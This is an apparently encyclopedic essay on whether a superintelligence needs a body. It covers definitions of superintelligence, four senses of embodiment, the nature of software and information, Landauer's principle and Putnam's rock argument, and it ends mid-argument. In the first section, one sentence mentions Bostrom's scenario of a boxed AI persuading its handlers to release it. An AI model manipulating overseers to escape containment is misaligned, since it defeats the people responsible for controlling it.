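# Does Superintelligence Need a Body? Embodiment, Physical Instantiation and the Nature of Software

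## What superintelligence and embodiment mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most writers today discuss artificial superintelligence, which they usually picture as software that runs in data centres and acts on the world through text, code and network connections. Some philosophers, biologists and roboticists reject that picture. They hold that thinking depends on having a body, or on being alive, so a program could never be intelligent in the full sense, however fast the computer. Their opponents hold that intelligence consists in processing information in the right way, whether neurons or transistors do the processing.

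The two sides talk past each other more than they need to, partly because "embodied" has at least four meanings in this literature. A program running on a server can count as embodied under two of them. The claim that intelligence needs a body also comes in much stronger and weaker versions, and some of the best-known arguments against machine minds are about conscious experience rather than intelligence.

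### Superintelligence as a level of performance

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly describes an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in nearly every domain of interest.

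Superintelligence requires very high ability across many domains. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* excludes Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was smart in only one narrow domain. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), proposed that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But no machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, where perfect play always draws. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* therefore requires performance in every cognitive domain to be either far above human level or the best possible.

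All of these definitions are based on performance, and none specifies a material, a shape or limbs. Bostrom left the implementation open and gave as examples a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured cortical tissue, the last of which is alive. The meaning of the word therefore does not imply that a superintelligence needs a body. Anyone who believes it does has to argue that no system could perform at this level without one. The definitions are also no evidence that software can reach that level.

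Whether the definition of superintelligence requires a body depends partly on what counts as a task. Read literally, "practically every field" includes surgery and bricklaying, which require a body. Good's phrase, "intellectual activities", is the safer guide, because a system that cannot lift a brick may still be the best structural engineer there is. Even controlling a body is partly an intellectual task, since something has to work out the movements. Chalmers's measure allows for this by counting both behaviour and dispositions, meaning what a system would do in circumstances it has not yet met. On that measure, a program that could run a robot arm expertly if connected to one has the skill even if nobody ever connects them. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence without limbs, on an isolated computer with a text interface as its only link to the outside, and thought it might persuade its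 handlers to let it out.

### Four meanings of "embodied"

In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke quoted Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier's claim that intelligence "requires a physical instantiation, a body". The claim treats a physical instantiation and a body as the same requirement, but a running laptop is a physical instantiation of its programs, and few people would call it a body. Ziemke counted six notions of embodiment that researchers use. Four senses matter most for the question about software.

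A process is *physically instantiated* when some physical system carries it out. Good used "embodiment" in this sense when he wrote that memory and meaning both need it in an ultraintelligent machine. He meant that the machine must hold them in some physical form. Every running program meets this condition, so a superintelligence must be embodied in this sense, but the requirement doesn't exclude any proposed design.

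A system is *situated* when a continuing loop of perceiving and acting links it to an environment, which may be digital. Stan Franklin, whom Ziemke quotes, held that software "with no body in the usual physical sense" can be intelligent if it is an autonomous agent coupled to its surroundings. In 1999, Quick and colleagues proposed a looser condition for embodiment, under which a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some states of E can disturb the state of X and some states of X can disturb the state of E. Their own example was a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which counts as embodied because the wind wears at the rock and the rock diverts the wind. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment without including trivial cases. Requiring perception and action excludes the rock, but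 those two terms then need defining too.

A system is *bodied* when it has sensors and moving parts through which it interacts directly with the physical world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that an intelligent system needs its representations to be grounded in the physical world, or roughly, linked to the things they are about, and he thought this required sensors and actuators. Ziemke declined to treat bodied systems as a separate category because it is hard to say how a sensor differs from any other channel of influence. This is a fair worry, since even a server has thermometers and fans. But those serve to keep the machine cool, and a language model running on it ordinarily neither reads the thermometers nor controls the fans, so the distinction is clear enough in the cases that matter here.

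A system is *alive*, in the sense used here, if it maintains itself by continually making and repairing its own parts, as a cell does. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such systems autopoietic and held, roughly, that cognition is what living systems do when they interact with their environment. Cars and robots are not autopoietic, because other processes produce their parts. A humanoid robot running a language model therefore fails their test, as does a server running one.

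Take a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, running on a server with access to a web browser.

| Sense of "embodied" | What it requires | Language model with a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Physically instantiated | Some physical system carries out the process | Yes: the server's chips do |
| Situated | A continuing loop of perceiving and acting, in a digital or physical environment | Yes: it opens a page, clicks or types, and takes in the result |
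| Bodied | Sensors and moving parts that meet the physical world directly | No |
| Alive | The system makes and repairs its own parts | No: technicians replace what fails |

Small changes to the example change the answers. Without the browser, a model that answers one question and stops is hardly situated. If engineers connect it to a robot's cameras and arms, it has a body but is still not alive. For a bacterium, the answer to all four questions is yes, yet it cannot do arithmetic. So embodiment is plainly not enough for general intelligence, and the dispute is over whether it is necessary.

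Historical embodiment, a notion on Ziemke's list that cuts across these four, depends on a system's past. Riegler called a system embodied if it has gained competence within the environment in which it developed, and he allowed that computer programs might qualify if they arose by self-organisation rather than explicit design. Language models acquire most of their abilities through training on text rather than explicit programming, but it is debatable whether a large collection of text counts as an environment.

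### How strong a claim?

Someone who says that intelligence needs a body may mean that nothing could be intelligent without one, even in principle. They may mean that a system needs a body to learn, whether or not it still needs one afterwards. Or they may mean only that building robots is the most likely practical route to intelligence. The evidence for or against each claim would be quite different.

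The strongest claim is that intelligence is impossible in principle without a body, and a single bodiless intelligence would refute it. Maturana and Varela make this claim about cognition. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) comes close to it. The paper argues that the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, depend on language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that chatbots currently lack embodiment and, apparently, awareness. Much of its evidence comes from the psychology of intelligence, animal behaviour and the history of writing. This evidence helps explain how humans came to produce theories and symphonies, but a further argument is needed to show that nothing could produce them another way.

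Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, made the claim about learning. In a 1996 passage that Ziemke quotes, he observed that a neural network without a body has no up or down, front or back, inside or outside, and he called the odds against its generalising as people do "overwhelming". He proposed putting neural networks into humanoid robots. Even if he was right, a system would need a body only at some point in its history. Software costs almost nothing to copy, as Bostrom points out, so engineers could copy a robot's trained network onto a server, and Dreyfus's point about learning gives no reason to expect the copy to lose its intelligence.

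The practical claim is that the right body reduces the computing a program has to do. In 1998 Lund, Webb and Hallam gave a small wheeled robot two microphones, set as far apart as a cricket's ears, to model how crickets steer towards sound. According to Ziemke, this placement reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond to particular frequencies. That is a good reason to build such a body, but it doesn't show that a program couldn't do the computing itself. Bostrom, though neutral about implementation, also found a use for sensors. One route to superintelligence he considered was to imitate the brain, which requires rich sensory input. He suggested video cameras, microphones and tactile sensors, with robot limbs and a speaker for interaction. He regarded all this as the easy part and was more worried about the brain's initial architecture.

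### Mechanical procedures, functionalism and symbol systems

The case for software rests on a few ideas from logic and philosophy. A mechanical procedure, or algorithm, is a set of exact steps, such as long division, that a person or a machine can follow without insight or judgement. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reduces such procedures to very simple operations. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. To add one to a binary number, the head starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine produces 1100 (twelve) without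 any understanding of numbers.

Turing also showed that a single machine of this kind can do the work of any other if someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most logicians and computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. Modern AI systems also carry out mechanical procedures. A language model consists of many stored numbers, and running it means doing arithmetic on them. Nobody wrote rules for its answers, but each step in computing them is mechanical, as in long division.

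Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is whatever state injury causes and that leads to distress and wincing. If silicon can support a state with the same role, it can support pain, much as a clock may run on a spring or on quartz. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with the later book, described the extreme case, whole brain emulation. Researchers would scan slices of a brain, build a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) also mentions a slower method, gradually replacing the brain's parts. If either method preserves all the roles, a functionalist should expect it to preserve the mental states too.

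Functionalism is a view about what minds can be made of, and it does not imply that a mind can do without a body. If a mental state's role includes guiding hands and registering touch, functionalism requires hands or something that does their job. Ziemke notes that classical cognitive science took functionalism as its basis and concentrated on "disembodied" computation, which may be why people so often assume that functionalism and disembodiment go together.

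In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave the classic statement that symbol processing suffices for intelligent action. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures and works on those structures to produce new ones. The standard example is a computer running a program. The hypothesis implies both that a symbol system can be intelligent and that anything intelligent, including a person, is a symbol system. Newell and Simon supported it with experiments in which people worked through logic problems and puzzles step by step, and with programs that solved the same problems with the same steps. "Physical" here means only that the system must be physically instantiated.

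The strength of the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. Newell and Simon meant tokens with a recognisable meaning, such as one for *dog* and one for *tail*, which a program can combine. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that if any signal counts, including the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory, then everyone except dualists (who think the mind is non-physical) and mystics already accepts that symbols are sufficient for intelligence. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any process that can be digitised. Language models fit this loose definition much better than the strict one, because nobody can say what most of their stored numbers stand for. Where these models act intelligently, they support the idea that computation can suffice for intelligence, but they count against the idea that intelligence requires symbols of Newell and Simon's kind.

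### Intelligence and consciousness

Newell and Simon made a claim about intelligent *action*, not about whether a symbol system would feel anything. The definitions of superintelligence also use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, which is separate from consciousness, or whether the system experiences anything. Bostrom made this distinction in 1998, when he left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experiences.

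John Searle and Ned Block argued that a computer could emulate a human brain and still have no mind. As Chalmers reads them, they rely on the thought that a system might duplicate human behaviour yet lack something "internal", such as consciousness, understanding or intentionality (the property thoughts have of being about things). Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he sets their arguments aside in his own argument about superintelligence by stipulating that he will measure intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He reasons that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

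In a way, this settles the question by definition. Someone who thinks intelligence requires real understanding will deny that such a system is intelligent, but that objection is about the word and gives no reason to expect the system to fail at physics. People use "understanding" both for an inner grasp that no test could reveal and for the ability to explain, apply and extend what one has learned. If software lacks understanding in the second sense, it will make mistakes that testers can look for.

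Other critics did make claims about ability. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human thinking. Chalmers replies that a superintelligence need not be computational. Dreyfus's target was rule-following with symbols, and he could accept that another kind of mechanical system, such as a neural network, might succeed. Ordinary computers run neural networks, so his argument does not rule out superintelligent software. Penrose, however, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, engineers might still build a superintelligent machine that exploits those processes, but a program on an ordinary computer could not do the same work.

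## Whether software is physical, abstract or informational

Whether a program could be intelligent depends partly on what a program is. If it is an abstraction, like a number, it is hard to see how it could do anything, including think. If it is a physical object, it may seem to have a body already, which would settle the dispute about embodiment. Philosophers have defended both views and several in between, while some physicists would describe both the program and the machine as information.

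### What the word "program" names

Lawyers had to face the question in the 1970s, because patents protect machines and processes while copyright protects texts. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary code to another. According to *Mind the Gap* (Wiggershaus, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the nature of programs, the court treated the method as something a person could carry out in their head. A commission set up by Congress later recommended protecting programs by copyright. One of its members, the writer John Hersey, dissented, arguing that copyright had only ever covered communication with human minds, whereas a program communicates with a machine.

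According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, the philosopher James Moor held in 1978 that people can examine any program either as encoded instructions or as a physical pattern in some medium, and that no program exists without a medium, even if it is only a sheet of paper. He also denied that there is a deep distinction between software and hardware. Someone at the factory who swaps a computer's circuits to change what it does may regard those circuits as software, while a programmer who never touches them will call them hardware. On ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, a program was a setting of switches.

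Timothy Colburn called software a "concrete abstraction" because a program has both a medium of description, the programming language, and a medium of execution, the circuitry. Programmers write for any machine that can run the code, yet there is no software without some machine or storage device. In *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, the philosopher Nurbay Irmak objects that nothing can be both concrete and abstract, since "concrete" means having a place in space and time and "abstract" means having none. This is a good objection to Colburn's phrase, but it weakens his observation less, since programs plainly have a written side and a running side, though it is unclear whether any single thing has both.

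Irmak distinguishes software from its algorithm, text, copies and executions by asking which of them can perish or change while the software survives. Turning off a computer ends an execution of Windows 7 and breaking a disc destroys a copy, but Windows 7 survives both. Firefox has one text for Windows and another for the Mac. Version 6.0.2 fixed two bugs in 6.0.1, which changed the algorithm, but nobody thought it was a new browser. Irmak concludes that software is distinct from all four and is an abstract artefact, much like a symphony, which has no location but which somebody composed at a certain date.

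Unlike a number, an abstract artefact can also cease to exist. Irmak's example is NIM, a game that the British firm Ferranti programmed in 1951 for a purpose-built computer. NIM would cease to exist if its authors were dead, every copy were destroyed, nobody ever ran it again and nobody remembered it. If a stranger later came up with the same algorithm, the result would be a new piece of software, even though the algorithm was not new.

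In *Software as an Information Artifact*, Wang, Guarino and colleagues (2014) reach a similar view from a smaller case. A programmer writes an alarm clock, finds a bug and changes the code. The computer had run the original code as written, so the bug was a mismatch between the code and what the programmer meant it to do. Fixing it produced a second piece of code, but the program is still the same one.

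Irmak openly starts from how programmers, users and courts talk about software, and the account fits their talk well, so it is a good guide to what people count as the same software. It is weaker evidence that there is a further object, besides the files and the running machines, that might be intelligent.

Duncan (2017) defines a program as a specification written in a programming language and embodied in an artefact that a physical machine can read. Hardware is an artefact whose operation produces the result of a calculation. This account helps explain errors. A circuit always follows the laws of physics, so it can malfunction only relative to what the program specifies. The account fits a trained language model less neatly. A damaged chip that gets a multiplication wrong violates the specification, but a model that confidently gives a false date for a battle may have done every multiplication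 correctly.

The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler denied that software exists. He argued that there are only voltages inside a computer, and that layers of programming language hide this from the user. Wiggershaus knows of nobody else who denies that there are programs. Kittler is right that an engineer who opened the case would find only physical parts in physical states, but the same reasoning would imply that there are no songs, only changes in air pressure. Two computers with quite different circuits can run the same spreadsheet, and a list of each machine's voltages wouldn't reveal what they have in common.

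Wiggershaus's own proposal makes most of this disagreement unnecessary. He points out that people can say a program is beautifully written and runs fast, although the first describes a text and the second a physical process. The sentence sounds normal because "program" has several related meanings and speakers switch between them, as they do with "book" when they complain that a book weighs two kilos and has a silly plot. On this view, texts, algorithms, files and processes are different things connected by implementation, so nothing has to be abstract and concrete at once.

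Switching between these meanings of "software" causes confusion in arguments. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer started a fierce dispute among computer scientists who hoped to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. He argued that such a proof covers an idealised machine and cannot guarantee what a real computer will do, because a real computer has physical parts that can fail. Arguments about whether "software" can think invite the same confusion, which people can avoid by saying what they mean by the word.

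### One model on two servers

Suppose a company trains a language model and copies its weights, the numbers that training produced, to two servers. Server A is running the model and answering a user's questions. Server B has the same file on its drive but is switched off. "The model" could mean an abstract function, a file or a running process.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use "model" for the abstract function that the network's architecture and weights define. Given a stretch of text, the function yields a probability for each possible next piece of text. If two servers each store a copy of the weights, there are two files but only one function, just as two printed multiplication tables don't make two multiplications. The function isn't located on either server. It also doesn't change. If engineers train the network further, the new weights define a different function,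 and the old one stays the same.

The files are ordinary physical things, patterns of electric charge or magnetisation in particular drives. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that weights change while developers build a model and usually stay fixed once it is in use. More training or a decaying drive could still change them. The file on A has an effect when the server reads it, because the state of the drive then determines the state of the memory. Meanwhile, the file on B does little except take up space.

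The process on A consists of events in chips. Its state changes constantly, even though the weights don't, because the system stores some intermediate results for every word in the conversation and uses them in later steps. The process consumes electricity, gives off heat and sends signals down a cable that make letters appear on the user's screen. Cutting the power ends the process but leaves both files intact.

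| | Where is it? | Does it change? | What does it cause? | How could someone destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract function | Nowhere | No | Nothing | Nobody could |
| File of weights | On each server's drive | Rarely, through retraining or damage | Sets the contents of memory when a computer reads it | Overwrite it or smash the drive |
| Running process | In the chips and memory of server A | Constantly | Heat, network signals, text on a screen | Stop the program or cut the power |

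The two physical items produce the answers. If a technician cuts the power to A, the replies stop, and if she starts B, a second source of replies appears, but the function stays the same in both cases. If she alters some of the numbers in A's memory, the answers may change, because A is now computing a different function. Each time, she affects the answers by acting on a machine, and she could do nothing to the function itself. If the function could produce answers by its own power, it would be odd that it did so through A and never through B, which holds exactly the same weights.

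The function still helps explain why A and B should give the same answer to the same question when both are running with the same settings and the same random choices. Similarly, because thirteen is prime, nobody can arrange thirteen chairs in several equal rows of more than one chair, though the number has no physical effect on the chairs. This leaves open whether we can also judge how intelligent a system is from a description at the level of the function, without mentioning its hardware. Michael Timothy Bennett thinks we cannot, and calls the opposite assumption "computational dualism".

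Beckmann and Butlin note that a commercial service may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while a single chip handles several conversations at once. Anyone looking for a mind in such a service might therefore prefer what they call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware is handling it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise favours virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation over abstract models and pieces of hardware. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers what a chatbot's word "I" might refer to and adds further candidates, such as all the conversations that one running process is serving. These proposals group the events differently, but none of them requires an event outside a machine, so a conversation that moves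 between three states is still physical.

Irmak's abstract artefact would be the company's product, which had a launch date and may keep its name through several updates. By Irmak's conditions, it would continue to exist after all its copies were destroyed, as long as its authors were alive, because they could write the program again. That is reasonable for NIM, whose rules are short enough to remember. But nobody can remember billions of weights, and unless the engineers could repeat the training exactly, a new run would produce different ones. So when the last copy of a trained model is lost, the model is in practice lost too, even if its makers are still alive.

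### Shannon's measure and Landauer's limit

Another way to make software physical is to treat the program as information and then argue that information belongs to physics. The argument starts from a definition that the American mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Suppose a source sends one of *n* symbols at a time, the *i*-th with probability *p*ᵢ. Its entropy, or average information per symbol in bits, is

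*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits on average, because each head carries only 0.15 bits and each tail 3.3. A coin with two heads gives 0 bits. Mishra (2026), in *Information Is Not Physical*, stresses that the formula describes the range of possible outcomes and does not measure what a message means. A source of random digits therefore gets the highest possible score, while a source that only ever sends one file gets zero, even if that file is the weights of a superintelligence.

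In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that logically irreversible operations, whose inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs, must release heat. The simplest is resetting a bit to 0, after which nobody can tell whether it was 0 or 1 before. A bit can be modelled as a particle in one of two wells. The reset leaves the particle in the left well, whichever well it started in. Halving the number of possible states lowers the memory's thermodynamic entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. At temperature *T*, the minimum heat is *kT* ln 2 per bit.

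At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, Landauer's limit is (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. For a gigabyte, which is 8 × 10⁹ bits, it is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. A ten-watt light bulb uses that much in roughly two trillionths of a second. Computers dissipate far more than this minimum. In 2014 the most efficient switching operations took about 1,000 *kT*, over a thousand times Landauer's limit. The limit also applies only to irreversible steps. In principle, engineers could build a computer from reversible operations, and it would have no minimum heat output until they had to clear its memory.

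The amounts are so small that nobody tested the principle for about fifty years. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) used a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, floating in water. A camera tracked it, and every 10 milliseconds a computer set voltages on nearby electrodes to push the particle as though it sat in a landscape with two valleys. To erase the bit, the physicists lowered the ridge between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge again and removed the tilt. The particle ended up in the right-hand valley wherever it had started.

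Their control makes the experiment convincing. They ran the same cycle without the tilt, so the particle could finish on either side and the number of possible states remained two. Fast cycles take extra work, so they measured cycles of various lengths and extrapolated to infinitely slow ones. Erasure then took 0.71 *kT* of work, with an uncertainty of 0.03, and the predicted value was 0.693. The control took 0.05 *kT*, and the predicted value was zero. Some individual cycles took less work than the limit, as the theory allows, because the limit applies only to the average.

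Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a similar experiment with a glass bead that a laser held in one of two places. They too found that the average heat approached Landauer's limit as the cycles got longer, although the bead finished on the wrong side at least 5% of the time. The minimum heat is lower when erasure sometimes fails, and by their formula a procedure that succeeds 95% of the time need only give off about 0.49 *kT*. This is why Jun and colleagues took care to make erasure complete.

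### From a cost to a thing

Landauer summed up his view in the slogan "information is physical", which can mean that information always needs a physical carrier or that information is itself a physical thing. The experiments support only the first, more modest reading, although they seem to many people to confirm the slogan. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to clouds of ultracold atoms. The physicist Jens Eisert told TU Wien that the work confirmed "information and quantum physics are indeed intertwined", which may be true but does not show that information is itself a physical thing.

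Mishra points out that the energy is needed to erase a bit. An idealised bit can stay in memory without using any. Energy is conserved, whereas operations on a memory can increase or decrease the number of bits in it. The work needed to erase a bit also depends on how the memory is built. The figure is *kT* ln 2 for two equal wells, but *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment with unequal wells in which erasing a bit could take less work.

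Suppose server B's drive holds an exact copy of the file on server A, and a device clears B's copy by going through both files together and flipping a bit on B wherever the matching bit on A is 1. All of B's bits are now 0, but anyone with A's file could run the procedure backwards and restore B's. The operation is therefore logically reversible, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat it releases. Clearing the file on A without a copy to compare it with would release at least the full Landauer minimum. This suggests that the heat doesn't measure an amount of something inside B's file, since the minimum depends on the contents of a drive in another building.

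*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, a thesis by the philosopher Christopher Timpson, calls the stronger reading of the slogan a category error. Ink marks on a page are physical, but their content is a different sort of thing, and the need for something to write on doesn't make that content an object. The files and the function differ in the same way. Two files are physical tokens of one type, and experiments on heat concern the tokens.

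With the phrase "it from bit", the American physicist John Wheeler made the much bolder suggestion that every physical thing and every law of physics derives its existence from answers to yes-or-no questions. Mishra accepts this as a remark about knowledge, since people learn about the world through measurements they can record in bits. As a claim about what exists, it does not easily explain the time before there were observers to ask questions. Even if Wheeler was right, his claim would hardly help either side in the dispute about embodiment. Arms and legs would come from bits as much as microchips do, so a robot would still differ from a server, and people could still disagree about whether the difference mattered.

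Landauer and the physicist David Deutsch treat information as a physical quantity, something like charge or energy. On this view, it is unsurprising that erasing information has physical effects. But a photon, a transistor and a carved stone can all carry the same bit with no mass, charge or material in common, and it is hard to name a physical quantity they share.

Information may instead be an abstraction that physical things carry but that does nothing itself. Mishra finds this view coherent but unsatisfying, because it seems to leave physicists with no reason to care about information. *Information is not physical* (2014), an earlier essay, offers an answer to this worry. It argues that physics should ask about the carriers, for instance how long a given system in a given environment can keep a record and how often a reader will misread it. These questions are hard but have practical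 answers, and physicists can work on them without a theory of abstract information.

Mishra holds that information is the structure of the alternatives open to a physical system. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the same event can carry different amounts in different settings. Finding a particle in one of two equally likely places yields 1 bit, and finding it in one of eight yields 3. This view fits Shannon's formula well and makes sense of Landauer's principle, since erasing a bit removes an alternative.

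Mishra wants the alternatives that count to be objective, meaning the states a system could have reached given the laws of nature and its initial conditions. But if the laws are deterministic, those conditions allow only one outcome, and every event carries zero bits. To get a useful number, somebody has to leave out some detail of the initial conditions, and the number depends on which detail they leave out. Bits can still be legitimate quantities on this view, but their values depend on how the system is described.

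Answering the question about software doesn't require choosing between the abstract view and Mishra's. Neither makes information a substance that could exist or act without a carrier, and Landauer and Deutsch hold that information is itself physical. On all three views, the file on server B can't answer anyone's question until somebody turns the server on.

### Does everything compute?

Pancomputationalism goes further than "information is physical" and holds that every physical process is a computation. The computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram developed versions of it, in the spirit of Wheeler's phrase. If it is true, brains, bodies and thunderstorms all compute, as laptops do, and it may seem arbitrary to deny that a program is intelligent on the grounds that it only computes.

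In *Pancomputationalism*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2014) considers what "this is all computation" could mean when said of a bouncing ball. It could mean that bouncing is nothing but computing, that some computational description fully explains how the ball moves, or only that such a description is often useful. Müller accepts the third claim, which he regards as a helpful metaphor.

If bouncing is nothing but computing, then the computation must settle all the physical facts, and two processes that perform the same computation must be physically the same. Müller thinks this is absurd. A weather model that reproduced a hurricane's computation would have to produce a hurricane, which weather models don't do. Two machines made of different parts can also run the same program, so the program doesn't determine what its hardware is like. Müller quotes Deutsch, who is open to a role for information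 in physics, as also saying that the laws of computation are independent of the hardware and so cannot explain it.

A pancomputationalist could reply that the weather model doesn't really perform the hurricane's computation, because it tracks wind and pressure at points kilometres apart, while the hurricane "computes" the path of every molecule. But if only a hurricane can perform a hurricane's computation, then "computation" just means physical process, and the claim that everything computes becomes the tautology that everything physical is physical. It no longer gives us a reason to think that a program could do whatever a brain does.

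A different problem for the claim about explanation is that one process fits many computational descriptions. Müller's example is the string 000110111001, where the first eight digits are four pairs of inputs and the last four are the outputs, so 00 gives 1, 01 gives 0, 10 gives 0 and 11 gives 1. Read in the usual way, this is a test of whether two digits match. Müller suggests that one might take it for addition, but it is addition, without carrying, only if 0 and 1 swap roles throughout. Nothing in the string, or in a device that produced it, determines which reading is correct. Hilary Putnam went much further, arguing that nearly any object could count as running nearly any program, so anyone who says that server A is running a language model needs to explain why that is true of A and false of a rock.

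Pancomputationalism gives little support to people who expect software to be intelligent. It implies that a puddle computes as it evaporates, so computing alone can't make a system intelligent. They need to say which computations do, and the ordinary idea of computing, on which laptops compute and puddles don't, is more useful for that.

### Physical, but not thereby bodied

A superintelligence made of software would be a running process, or a great many of them. It would run in one or more places and use electricity, and someone could interrupt it by cutting the power. So the objection that software is too abstract to do anything fails, because it applies only to the abstract function that the software computes, which nobody expects to do anything. A weaker version of the objection is correct, though, because a file of weights on an idle drive is not thinking, whatever it might do once somebody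 loads it.

A running process is always physically instantiated, then, but it doesn't follow that it needs a body. Server A needs only chips, memory and a power supply to run the model. It doesn't need eyes or hands, or even any particular chips, since the company can move the conversation to other hardware halfway through. A robot and a server are equally physical, so if the robot could be intelligent and the server couldn't, the reason would have to be something only the robot has, such as a way to touch things and be touched.

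## When a physical machine counts as running a program

An engineer would say that a server is running a language model and that a rock is not. Philosophers call the relation between a program and a machine that runs it *implementation*. Some of them think that no fact about the machine settles whether it is running a program, and that it does so only in the sense that an observer chooses to describe it that way. If they are right, the program can't be what makes a machine intelligent. People who expect software to be intelligent usually hold that anything running the right program would be intelligent. If an observer could equally well describe a rock as running that program, then either the rock is intelligent too or the program doesn't explain the machine's intelligence.

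In either case, the server would still answer questions and the rock would not. The dispute is about whether running the right program explains this difference.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam did more than any other philosopher to establish functionalism, arguing that mental states are like the states of a Turing machine. By 1988 he had turned against it, and in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* he offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract device with a limited number of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof and gives the best-known reply.

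Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits on a beach from noon to 12:04. Light and gravity constantly act on the rock, so Putnam assumes that its complete physical state never exactly repeats. The states it passes through in the first minute form a set, p1, those in the second minute form p2, and so on. No state belongs to two sets, so an observer can freely label each set A or B.

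| Minute | State of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | A |
| 2 | p2 | B |
| 3 | p3 | A |
| 4 | p4 | B |

For the rock, "being in A" means being in p1 or p3, and "being in B" means being in p2 or p4. Over the four minutes, the rock went from A to B to A to B, just as the automaton does, so by Putnam's standard it ran the automaton. This method doesn't depend on any special feature of the rock or the automaton. With more slices of time, it can match the rock to any sequence of states, including the sequence a computer goes through when it runs a program. The rock would therefore have a mind if having a mind only required running the right automaton.

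Putnam admitted that nobody can label inputs and outputs this freely, since a rock doesn't accept typed input or print answers. For automata that have inputs and outputs, he claimed only that any system with the right ones implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. If he was right, two systems that behave alike automatically run the same programs. That would still be a problem for functionalists, who thought they had improved on behaviourism by considering what happens inside a system.

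In 1990 John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in less detail. He suggested that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall of a room is running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that observers assign computation to a machine and that it is not part of the machine's physics.

### What the rock would have done

Some people object that "p1 or p3" is an artificial state, because its two halves share only a label. Chalmers has some sympathy with this objection but doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. He objects instead that the rock matches the automaton only in the states that actually occurred. An automaton's rule covers every case, so a system that implements it must go from any state labelled A to a state labelled B, however it reached the first state.

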